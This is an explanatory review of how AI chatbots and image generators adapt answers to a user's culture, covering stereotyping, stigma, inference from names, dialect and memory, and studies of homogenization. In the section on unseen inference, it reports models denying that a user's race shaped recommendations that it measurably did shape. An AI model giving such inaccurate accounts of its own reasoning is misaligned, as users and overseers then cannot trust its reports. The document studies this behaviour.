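# Stereotyping and stigma when AI systems adapt text and images to a user's culture

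## What cultural adaptation is and how it can do harm

Cultural adaptation means changing an AI system's output to suit a culture that the user has named or the system has inferred. Chatbots do this when they recommend food, draft a wedding speech or give advice about a quarrel with a parent. Image generators do it when they fill in what a kitchen or a bride looks like. Adaptation can make a system far more useful, since advice that suits a household in Manchester may be no help in Kano. But it can also do harm, because a system with little information beyond a group label may stereotype the group or repeat a prejudice that already seriously harms some of its members.

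In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot to plan a Sunday family dinner. With no further information, the chatbot might suggest roast chicken, potatoes and a green salad. If the user adds that the family lives in Nigeria, it might suggest jollof rice with fried plantain instead. It might also suggest the Nigerian menu if the user mentions no country but signs the message "Ngozi". In that case the chatbot is guessing the user's culture from her name alone, and a woman who has never lived outside Leeds may have the same name.

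A cultural cue is anything a system can take as a sign of culture, such as a name, language, dialect, place or stated identity. Names are a common cue. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examines how they shape the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Cultural adaptation is easy to confuse with translation, localization and personalization. Translation would give Ngozi the roast chicken menu in Igbo. Localization fits the output to a place or market, so it would keep the chicken but give prices in naira and replace whatever local shops do not stock. Personalization uses what the system knows about this particular user, for instance that one of the children has a nut allergy. Cultural adaptation changes the dish itself because of what people in the user's group supposedly eat. Real products combine all of these, and researchers have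 not settled on the boundaries between them. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), on English–Japanese translation, treats as an open question whether models apply their cultural knowledge when they translate. Many researchers also count a user's country as personal information, although millions of other people share it.

### What stands in for a culture

In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) define culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that people develop and keep changing as they interact. Chatbots don't observe culture in this sense. They rely on a proxy, usually a country, language, religion or ethnicity, on the assumption that people who share it also share practices. Liu et al. reviewed 127 publications and found that most work relies on standard language or country boundaries.

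Culture varies a great deal within countries. Tofu pudding, for example, is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north, according to the same review. Values vary too. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to a questionnaire about moral values from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants.

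Language is also a poor guide to a user's culture, because many societies can share one language. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models how acceptable people in various societies find everyday behaviour. Algerians and Saudis had given different ratings in the same Arabic survey, but none of the models reproduced the difference, whether asked in English or in Arabic.

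Giving each person a single cultural label works badly for people with more than one background. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students by name, found that a Western first name raised the perceived status of East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls. The models evidently responded to the combination of backgrounds, which a single label such as "Asian" would hide.

Cultures also change while the label stays the same. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs for several decades. The models placed most countries fairly close to their latest surveyed position. But for the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, the survey round that best matched a model's placement was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest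 one, depending on the model. Daryani and her co-authors warn that treating a society as unchanging encourages an essentialist view of it, in which traits observed at one moment are taken to be permanent features of the group.

### The kinds of harm

A stereotype is a belief about a group that someone applies to a member without evidence about that member. It can be flattering or true of most of the group, but it is often out of date. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 AI answers to personal dilemmas set in ten countries with World Values Survey results. The models' advice was generally more individualist than local opinion. Japan was the only country where it was less individualist, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes overriding the values Japanese people now report in surveys. A user in Japan who asks about a career move may therefore get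 advice based on an outdated view of Japanese values.

Flattening means showing a varied group through a narrow set of features, whether or not these are familiar stereotypes. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an image generator that produces a mosque when a user asks for a symbol of Islam. The image isn't false, but it leaves out the term's political, historical, artistic and geographical meanings. They count both this kind of simplification and plain omission as forms of cultural erasure.

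Stigma is a mark of disgrace attached to a group or condition that lowers how others value or treat the people who bear it. In India, it attaches to Dalits, the people whom the caste system treated as untouchable. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a test with an email in which the writer introduces himself as Rohan Kamble, "a Dalit researcher". Google's Gemini returned a polished version that kept the surname but dropped the word "Dalit", as if the caste he had chosen to state were better left out.

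An answer can also reflect a culture accurately and still carry a stigma. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that in Chinese, models rated the same account of depression as less severe than they did in English, and were less likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference among people. If local attitudes play down depression, a model that reproduces them accurately gives a depressed user less encouragement to seek help.

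Markedness means treating one group as normal and describing others mainly by how they differ from it. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was asked to complete a sentence about what people usually eat for breakfast, it answered with eggs, toast or cereal. Mistral Large and the Chinese model Qwen3-8B gave much the same list. These answers present a Western breakfast as what "people" eat, without calling it Western, while a breakfast of congee would normally get a cultural label. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, describes a related habit called othering. Writers often present affection for robots as peculiarly Japanese, although people in many countries form such attachments.

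Scholars classify these effects as representational harm, which is damage caused by how a system portrays people. A different kind of harm comes from withholding something from people, such as a loan or a job. The first can lead to the second, since an employer who reads only oversimplified descriptions of a group may let them influence hiring. But the descriptions can demean people even if no such decision follows.

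### Judging by category and judging by the person

Psychologists studied the underlying problem in people long before chatbots existed. Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, proposed that people form impressions of one another along a continuum, which runs from relying on the other person's social category to relying on that person's particular attributes, which psychologists call individuating information.

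People usually begin forming an impression of someone by placing them in a category. In the model that *Social categorization* (Freeman, 2024) summarizes, the available cues produce one dominant category, which tends to activate the stereotypes associated with it. Those stereotypes then influence the impression. Perceivers who are attentive or motivated may go on to consider evidence about the individual.

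In the dinner example, the name "Ngozi" is weak evidence about a group. The statement that the family lives in Nigeria is firmer, but it still only places them in a category of more than 200 million people. Her father's diabetes and her single gas ring are individuating information, which should outweigh anything the system holds about Nigerian cooking in general. The comparison with human psychology has limits, since a chatbot has no obvious counterpart to a person's motivation to be fair, but the distinction between group evidence and individuating information still applies. That distinction also underlies cultural humility, a stance that treats the user as the authority on their own culture.

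### Why developers adapt at all

Even if a developer responds to these risks by making a system ignore cultural cues, its answers will still reflect a culture. A model's default culture is the set of values and settings it produces when it has no cue. For current language models, this default is usually closer to Western norms than to others.

Training data is the most likely source of harm when AI systems adapt content to a user's culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this data comes mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a Data Provenance Initiative audit of more than 1,800 datasets. The audit traced the vast majority to Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Dataset creators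 in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2 percent.

The best-known measurement is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, whose later version covers five OpenAI models released up to May 2024. They asked each model ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as respect for authority and the importance of God. They plotted the answers on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and gender equality. When the prompt gave no cultural cue, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

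Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, several of them Chinese. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, which matches the earlier general lean, but their exact positions were less reliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between actual countries, so it would be unwise to equate any given model with a particular country such as Finland.

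A model's default views may not match those common in its developer's country. Haslett and his co-authors tested ten Chinese and ten American models on moral questions, and both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models they were Chinese, reduced the skew only slightly.

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday life than opinion surveys do, with 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question offers four answers, each normal in some culture, and the full set covers twelve cultures. With no cultural cue, six models gave the United Kingdom and the United States a combined share of about 35 percent of their choices, compared with about 17 percent under an even split. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria received 3 percent each. These shares are corrected for how often each culture appeared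 among the options.

"Western" may be an inaccurate description of the default, which resembles the models' picture of America more than it resembles Americans. Eriksson and his co-authors also had their four models rate 150 everyday situations without naming any society. For three of the models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave when asked about the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the ratings with those of actual people in 90 societies, Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

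Developers therefore have a reason to adapt, and the simplest method is cultural prompting, which means telling a model which culture to write for or which culture's perspective to take. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in a given country, the average distance between its answers and the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The gap for Jordan shrank from 4.10 to 0.36. The method brought recent models closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but for the rest it either didn't help or widened the gap. Finland's gap grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

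Those prompts asked the model to play a role, but a chatbot normally answers a user who comes from a particular country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested that situation separately in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), using 101 survey questions and four newer models. They told each model, in a language of the country, where the user was from. This shifted the answers by 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the model's answers in English without that information. Hardly any of that shift brought the answers closer to the views of people in the country. The best model moved 0.038 closer, and Qwen3-235B moved slightly farther away.

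The benefit is also uneven, since the users whom models serve worst by default gain the least from naming their country. When Arora and colleagues asked models everyday questions, adding the user's location led the models to pick that culture's option 43 to 57 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. Explicitly asking for something locally appropriate raised this to between 50 and 66 percent, but it also widened the gap between well-documented cultures, such as the British and the South Korean, and poorly documented ones, such as the Ethiopian and the Assamese.

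### Two demands on the designer

In its published design guidance, Microsoft asks designers of AI products to deliver an experience that users would expect "given their social and cultural context". In a companion guideline, it asks them to ensure that a system's language and behaviour do not "reinforce undesirable and unfair stereotypes and biases".

Both guidelines are reasonable, but a single menu can satisfy one while breaching the other. Putting roast chicken on every user's menu applies no stereotype to Ngozi, but it ignores her context if she lives in Kano. If the system instead offers jollof rice to every Ngozi, many of them will be pleased, but the one in Leeds will see that it relied only on her name. A designer can meet both guidelines only by learning what the user expects, and neither guideline explains how to do that when the only clue is a name.

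## How systems infer a user's culture

A chatbot usually has no separate component that decides which culture a user belongs to. The language model produces its answer from all the text it has received, which can include the developer's instructions, notes from earlier conversations and the user's latest question, and any of this text may contain a cultural cue. Sometimes the cue leads the model to form something like a guess about the user, which researchers can detect. The cue can also change the answer without any such guess, by making certain continuations more likely. In that case, developers have no wrong guess to correct.

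### Stated identity

Users often mention their background in passing, for instance when they ask what a Korean employee should give a departing boss. They can also write it into a profile, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to every new conversation. A developer can put the same information in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. The cues were names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, each in two versions. They were tested on eight tasks, such as medical advice and judging who was at fault in a quarrel, which gave 24 combinations of task and attribute. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of these combinations when the user's own message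 stated the attribute, but in only one when the sole cue was a name in the system prompt.

Some researchers suspect that models treat a stated identity as a request for personalization, even when it has nothing to do with the question. A user who mentions being Nigerian to explain a visa problem may not want a Nigerian menu when they later ask for dinner ideas. An explicit profile can also shift answers towards what is typical of the user's group.

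### Names

A name can reach a model through a signature, a CV or the user's account. It is also what ChatGPT most often remembers about a user, according to OpenAI research that Pawar and colleagues cite. They took 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and put them in the system prompt in the form "My name is ...". Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then answered everyday questions about food and drink, clothing, and traditions. The questions didn't name a country, and included what to have for breakfast, what colour to wear to a wedding and which values to instil in children.

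The researchers used another language model to classify whether each answer leaned towards the culture of the name, based mainly on the first suggestion. Its classifications matched human ones for 91 percent of 300 test answers. For each culture, the researchers then took the share of answers that leaned towards it when the prompt contained a name from that culture and subtracted the share that did so when the prompt contained no name. If Japanese suggestions came first in 12 percent of answers to prompts with Japanese names and in 2 percent of answers to prompts without a name, Japan would score 10 percentage points.

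Korean, Japanese, Russian and Indian names led to some of the strongest presumptions. Scores for Japan, Korea, India and the United States were 20 to 35 points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names led to more generic answers. Some scores for Switzerland, Canada and Sweden were below zero, meaning that a name from one of these countries made suggestions from that country slightly less common. A smaller test of GPT-4o mini gave similar results.

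Across all names, only about 5 percent of answers leaned clearly towards a culture. Many of the questions asked for something "traditional", which invites a cultural answer, and that word produced more presumptions than any other. The scores don't measure whether a suggestion was unwelcome, and Pawar and his co-authors acknowledge that someone called Takashi may be glad to have sushi suggested.

Names shared by several countries cause a different problem. Answers to "Carlos" leaned towards Mexico 13 percent of the time, the United States 11 percent, Spain 4 percent and Portugal 1 percent. The researchers also asked the models directly where each name came from. For 92.5 percent of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada as a possibility but chose another country, often the United States, when they could give only one. Guessing the United States for a single name like Mark is sensible,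 since far more people called Mark live there than in Canada, but a system that guesses this way for every user will be wrong about nearly every Canadian Mark.

### Language and dialect

Users can hardly avoid giving a cue to their culture through the language they write in. Pawar and his co-authors ran their experiment only in English because they considered the language of a prompt such a strong sign of background that it would outweigh the user's name. Language can still mislead, since many people who speak another language at home write to chatbots in English.

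Writing in a language also has a different effect from naming a culture. Weeber and colleagues summarize earlier research which found that asking a model to consider a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that population's views than addressing it in the country's language did. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which deals with relationship advice, likewise treats the two as separate influences. Switching from English to Korean therefore doesn't give a model the same information as writing "I'm Korean" in English.

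Dialect is a subtler cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, rewrote requests for medical, salary and legal advice in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people speak. They asked three models to infer the user's race from these requests. One model, OLMo 2, never inferred that the user was Black, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. The wording itself seems to have changed OLMo 2's advice, so a developer who tested only for guesses about race would have missed the effect.

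### Things the user mentions

People also reveal something about themselves through the foods, hobbies and places they mention. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández studied this in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), using 14,000 simulated conversations and three small open-weight models. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a demographic group, and then asked for advice over six rounds. In some conversations, every item the user mentioned was stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

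The researchers trained probes to examine how the model internally represented the user. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, in this case the user's group, from the numbers a model computes internally. The researchers trained the probes on introductions that stated a group and on others that gave no information. They then applied the probes later in the conversation to see which kind of introduction the model's internal state most resembled.

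The probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified users as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations in which they mentioned stereotypically Asian things without stating their race, compared with 7.4 percent of conversations on neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

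Stereotypical topics could override an identity the user stated. When White users mentioned things associated with another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened to users of other races who mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Llama's probe assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time.

A probe shows that information is present inside a model, but the model may not use it. The effects visible in the models' answers were smaller. Only Gemma's answers consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender. Llama's answers mentioned users' stated race less often.

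The researchers also tried to correct the models by adding the probe's weights to their internal state. This worked well for restoring an identity the user had stated. But when the user had not stated one, pushing the model towards "no information" generally made its answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

Real conversations contain far fewer such cues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used thousands of chatbot conversations and what the users had reported about themselves. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than those in the 2025 study, to infer each user's traits from a single conversation. For ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, less than the 73.2 it would have scored by always naming the most common group. It beat that strategy only for gender and English proficiency.

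The same study asked three smaller models questions about salaries, health and other matters after showing them the conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. Individual conversations could move the recommendation by as much as $20,000. The topic of conversation predicted the advice best. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talking about budgeting and job hunting lowered it.

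The topics people discuss still vary by group. People living in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often than others, and models were more likely to tell users who had discussed pets to see a doctor. Two groups can therefore receive different advice even when the model has inferred nothing about either.

### Stored memory

Several chatbots now save short notes about a user and apply them in later conversations, so a passing remark can become a lasting cue. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from ChatGPT. The notes came from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. In 96 percent of cases, a keyword search found no request from the user to remember anything. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share,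 95 percent, for 7,051 memory updates. It contrasts this with the statement on OpenAI's help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

About 28 percent of the notes contained personal data as the law defines it, and roughly two in five of those included details of the user's economic, social or cultural identity. More than half of the participants had at least one note in the law's specially protected categories, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT does not store such sensitive details unless the user asks. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the notes, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

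Most notes reflected what the user had written, so invented facts are probably a smaller problem than true ones that the system applies in the wrong place. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) showed that notes can affect answers on other subjects. They entered typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination into ChatGPT accounts, without naming a party. In new chats, answers to the Republican accounts referred more to the economy and local matters, while answers to the Democratic accounts referred more to democracy and global matters. The study was small and covered only politics, but a note about someone's religion or home country would affect later chats in the same way.

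Users would also struggle to predict what ChatGPT will save. Repeating the opinions up to ten times did not make it save them. In a discussion of abortion, it saved a note after eight messages, then saved two further opinions the first time they came up.

### Race and recommendations: the 2024 experiment

Many of these studies cite an earlier experiment that compared several cues. For *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The simulated users, who were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, asked for suggestions for American universities, or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated their race and asked the model to keep it in mind. Others wrote in a dialect associated with their group or mentioned something else linked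 to it, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no cue.

For each list of recommendations, the researchers used government statistics to calculate the average share of residents or students who belonged to the user's group:

Mean share (R, g) = (1 / |R|) × Σ (people of group g in r ÷ all people in r)

Here R is the list of recommended places, |R| is the number of places on it, g is the group, and the sum runs over every place r on the list. Small and large neighbourhoods count equally, so if a chatbot recommends three neighbourhoods that are 10, 20 and 60 percent Black, the mean share for a Black user is 30 percent.

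Stating a user's race had the largest effect on the models' recommendations, except for White users, whose recommendations hardly changed. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect made little difference to which places the models recommended, but it did affect the reasons they gave. When applicants described the same concerns about cost, the models emphasized part-time work more for those writing in a Black dialect and lenient admissions more for those writing in a Hispanic one.

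The result for associated things probably overstates the effect of an ordinary remark, because the researchers tested the models with the models' own stereotypes. They built their lists by prompting the same models to list things associated with each race, then removed the overlaps.

Removing every cue didn't make the recommendations neutral either, since they were closest to the ones White users received. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the White share of recommended universities was about 81 percent whether or not users had revealed that they were White. A high White share proves little by itself, because White people are the largest group in the country. It is more telling that users of other races had to mention their race to get recommendations that took it into account, while White users did not.

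American racial categories only partly indicate a person's culture. "Asian" covers people with roots in Korea and in India, and "Black" covers a recent arrival from Lagos and someone whose family has lived in Chicago for generations. The mean share also measures who lives in a place, which may have little to do with whether the user would like it there.

### How far the conclusions depend on the cue

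Later studies have tested related questions on newer models, with different tasks. In the most extensive, Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. They also measured how often each cue for a Black user led a model to infer that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
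| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | close to 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Without any cue, Llama and OLMo inferred that nearly every user was White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

The researchers then compared the advice given to Black and White users for each combination of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group did better. A conclusion based on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and somewhat less often for gender. Responses also depended more on the kind of cue than on the user's race. The correlation between responses to Black and White users with the same kind of cue was 0.98, compared with 0.66 for responses to one group across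 different cues.

Weeber and her co-authors found higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the results themselves, whereas Tonneau and his co-authors correlated the changes from an answer without a cue. Results will agree to some extent under any cue because some questions get a "yes" from almost every model, so the higher correlations are less reassuring than they seem. Weeber and her co-authors also found that, on two tasks, the direction of the difference between Black and White users depended on whether the cue was an explicit statement or an earlier conversation.

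The type of question matters too. When names appeared in the system prompt, Pawar and his co-authors found that models made strong cultural presumptions, while Weeber and her co-authors found almost no effect. One likely reason is that culture can shape an answer about wedding clothes much more than a yes-or-no answer about seeing a doctor. The names also differed, with one study drawing them from 30 countries and the other from voters in North Carolina. A finding that models do or don't infer culture from names therefore holds only for the kind of name and question that the researchers tested.

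### Inference that users cannot see

Users can ask a chatbot whether it has made assumptions about them, but its answer is unreliable. After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model whether the user's race had influenced it. When users had revealed their race only indirectly, the models acknowledged an influence at most 7.7 percent of the time.

The recommendations often contradicted the denials. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had played a part, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users were on average 17.1 percent Black, compared with 12.5 percent for users who gave no cue. The gap was similar or larger for several other models. But GPT-4o mini's university recommendations had practically the same Black share for Black users as for users who gave no cue, so not every denial was misleading.

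Asking a model what it has assumed about a user works no better. When simulated users in the 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the models what the user's race or gender was, at most 2 percent of the answers named the stereotyped group. The probes had detected that group far more often, and it also appeared in some of the stories and advice. A model generates the account of its reasons afterwards, as new text, so the account may not match whatever produced the earlier answer.

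Neplenbroek and colleagues found in 2026 that the topic of a real conversation changed the advice models gave. A model's denial that it had considered the user's background could therefore be true even if people from that background received different advice. Instructing the models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user helped only with political questions.

Users can learn more by repeating a request with the cue removed, for example in a new chat with memory switched off and no signature. The researchers did essentially this, but few people will do it for a dinner menu. Pawar and his colleagues want models to disclose their presumptions. A chatbot could tell Ngozi that it chose jollof rice because of her name, or ask her what the family likes to eat. Disclosure would help where the model has made a guess, but it would not have revealed that OLMo changed its advice in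 response to dialect, where the researchers found no guess to disclose.

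## How a group label pulls answers toward the group average

If a user states a background, or a developer writes it into the prompt, the model doesn't have to guess the user's group. But a label such as "Nigerian" contains nothing about how that user differs from other Nigerians, so with no other information, the model may give everyone in the group much the same answer. That answer can be a sensible guess or a stereotype, and the usual tests of cultural prompting don't distinguish between the two.

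### The usual test

Cultural prompts range from the name of a country to a description of one person. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses three prompts. The simplest asks the model for its "default judgment". The second asks it to answer from the values widely shared in a named culture, "avoiding stereotypes". The most detailed describes one respondent and asks for that person's view.

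Most studies, like the one by Tao and colleagues, then compare the model's survey answers with national averages. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asks questions such as "How important is religion in your life?", which the model must answer with a number from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important".

A model can match a group's average answer without giving an answer that anyone in the group gave. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 to a question and the other half answer 4. A model that answers 2 half of the time and 3 the rest of the time matches the national average of 2.5, but nobody in the country answered 2 or 3.

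Group membership is often weak evidence about an individual anyway. In the ratings of offensive text that *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) analyses, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of the differences between people who rated the same text. Yet the same information clearly improved predictions for whole groups. The study accounts for this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction, for the average of n people, into two parts:

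Expected squared error = model error + σ² / n

The model error is the part that better predictions could remove, and σ² is the unexplained variation between individuals. All of σ² remains when predicting one person's view (n = 1), but only a hundredth of it remains when predicting the average view of 100 people. A label that helps a great deal in predicting what 100 Nigerians think on average can therefore help very little in predicting what one person, such as Ngozi, thinks.

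### A test against individual respondents

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared models with individuals instead. They took 1,000 respondents from the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of eleven subject areas. Seven models answered the questions, and the most advanced was OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Each model answered under three conditions. In the first, it had no profile and answered from its "general perspective", which gave one set of default answers for all users. In the second, it first received a short list of facts about the respondent: age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, an invented conversation about careers or investments replaced the list. GPT-5 played the respondent in these conversations and mentioned the facts from the profile.

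Four of the study's measures matter most here. In their formulas, M is the model's list of 55 answers for a user, H is the user's own list, and C is the group centroid, which is the median answer to each question in the user's group.

Value alignment accuracy = average over all users of r(M, H)

Here r is the correlation between the two lists, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A model can reach much of its r without any information about the user, because nearly everyone gives high numbers on some questions. The default answers alone had an r between 0.336 and 0.599.

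Homogenization rate = share of users for whom distance(M, C) < distance(H, C)

This is the share of users whom the model placed closer to their group's typical answers than they really were. For a human baseline, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, whose answers were closer to typical than the user's about 50 percent of the time.

Variance ratio = spread of M within a group ÷ spread of H within the group

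Bias amplification = distance between groups in M ÷ distance between the same groups in H

A variance ratio below 1 means the model's answers differ less within a group than people's answers do. Bias amplification above 1 means the model makes groups look more different than they are.

| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Homogenization rate with profile | Variance ratio with profile | Bias amplification with profile |
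|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 0.581 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 0.749 | 1.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 0.485 | 1.397 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 0.565 | 1.457 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 1.037 | 1.770 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 0.573 | 1.399 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 0.554 | 0.951 |

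Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029. Averaged over the six ways of grouping respondents, it placed 80.8 percent of users closer to the group centroid than they really were. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve average accuracy by replacing individuals with a group prototype, which they call "alignment by stereotyping".

The five models that gained from a profile scored between 0.336 and 0.584 without one, but all scored between 0.605 and 0.617 with one. The scores may have converged because six facts about a person don't contain enough information for a more accurate prediction.

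To check whether the groups mattered, the researchers shuffled people's group membership 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. For the same five models, the true rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates on all six attributes, so these models did respond to the profile. But the test doesn't show how much of GPT-5.1's 80.8 percent came from group membership, because a model that gave moderate answers to everyone would be closer than most people to the centre of any group, even a random one.

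Most of the profile is also demographic rather than cultural. People of the same age, education or occupation can come from any culture, and a continent such as Asia includes both Japan and Yemen. University graduates from all countries, taken together, may typically answer much like the whole sample. The study therefore shows how a short personal profile affects a model's answers, but a label such as "Nigerian" or "Muslim" might have a stronger or weaker effect.

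### When the middle is the best guess

Suppose three people from the same group answer 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point question, and a model knows only which group they belong to. It can't tell them apart, so it gives the same number, g, for all three. Its total squared error is:

(2 − g)² + (5 − g)² + (8 − g)² = 3(g − 5)² + 18

The error is smallest when g is 5. Adding up the simple distances gives the same result, since the total is six points for a guess of 5 and more for any other guess.

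This sensible guess does badly on two of the measures, because the people who answered 2 and 8 both count as homogenized and the variance ratio is zero. Across 55 questions, hardly anyone matches the centroid exactly, so a model that gave everyone their group's typical answers would have a homogenization rate near 100 percent.

The model could reach the human baseline of 50 percent by answering each time as a randomly chosen member of the group. But in the example this would double the average squared error, from 6 to 12. The baseline describes how real people vary, and matching it is the wrong goal for a model given only the group label. Some compression towards the centre follows from having so little information.

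Predicting answers near the middle also works well. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that ignored demographic information and predicted the centre of the survey answers for every group. The baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 test configurations.

The results also depend on how researchers ask. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) examines political polling questions. When the researchers asked the model to simulate one person at a time, it heavily favoured the most probable answer, often with little or no variation. Its predictions were generally better when they asked directly how a group's answers were distributed. A model can therefore describe a group's variety reasonably well and still give each simulated member the same answer.

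Exaggerated differences between groups are stronger evidence of stereotyping, because a lack of information doesn't explain them. Suppose a second group answers 3, 6 and 9. The best guesses for the two groups are their averages, 5 and 6. These guesses preserve the real one-point gap, so bias amplification is 1. If the model instead answers 4 for the first group and 7 for the second, the gap is three times as large and bias amplification is 3. The exaggeration also makes the predictions less accurate, raising the average squared error from 6 to 7.

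Five of the seven models exaggerated group differences when given a profile, although Llama 3.1 70B barely did. GPT-5.1 made groups look slightly more alike than they are. It also reduced the variation within groups by almost half, but a good guesser with the same six facts would have reduced it too, so the homogenization rate of 80.8 percent is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 stereotyped anyone.

The evidence against Qwen2.5 7B is stronger. It exaggerated group differences by about 40 percent, and the profile made its answers less accurate than its default answers, so it clearly wasn't making the best use of the information. Zhong and colleagues also treat this model as evidence that compression isn't just a by-product of aiming for accuracy. Yet in the shuffling test, its homogenization was significant for only three of the six attributes.

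QwQ-32B exaggerated the differences between groups more than any other model, even though its answers varied slightly more within groups than people's did. The variance ratio is therefore not enough on its own, since it might make the model look as if it respected individuals.

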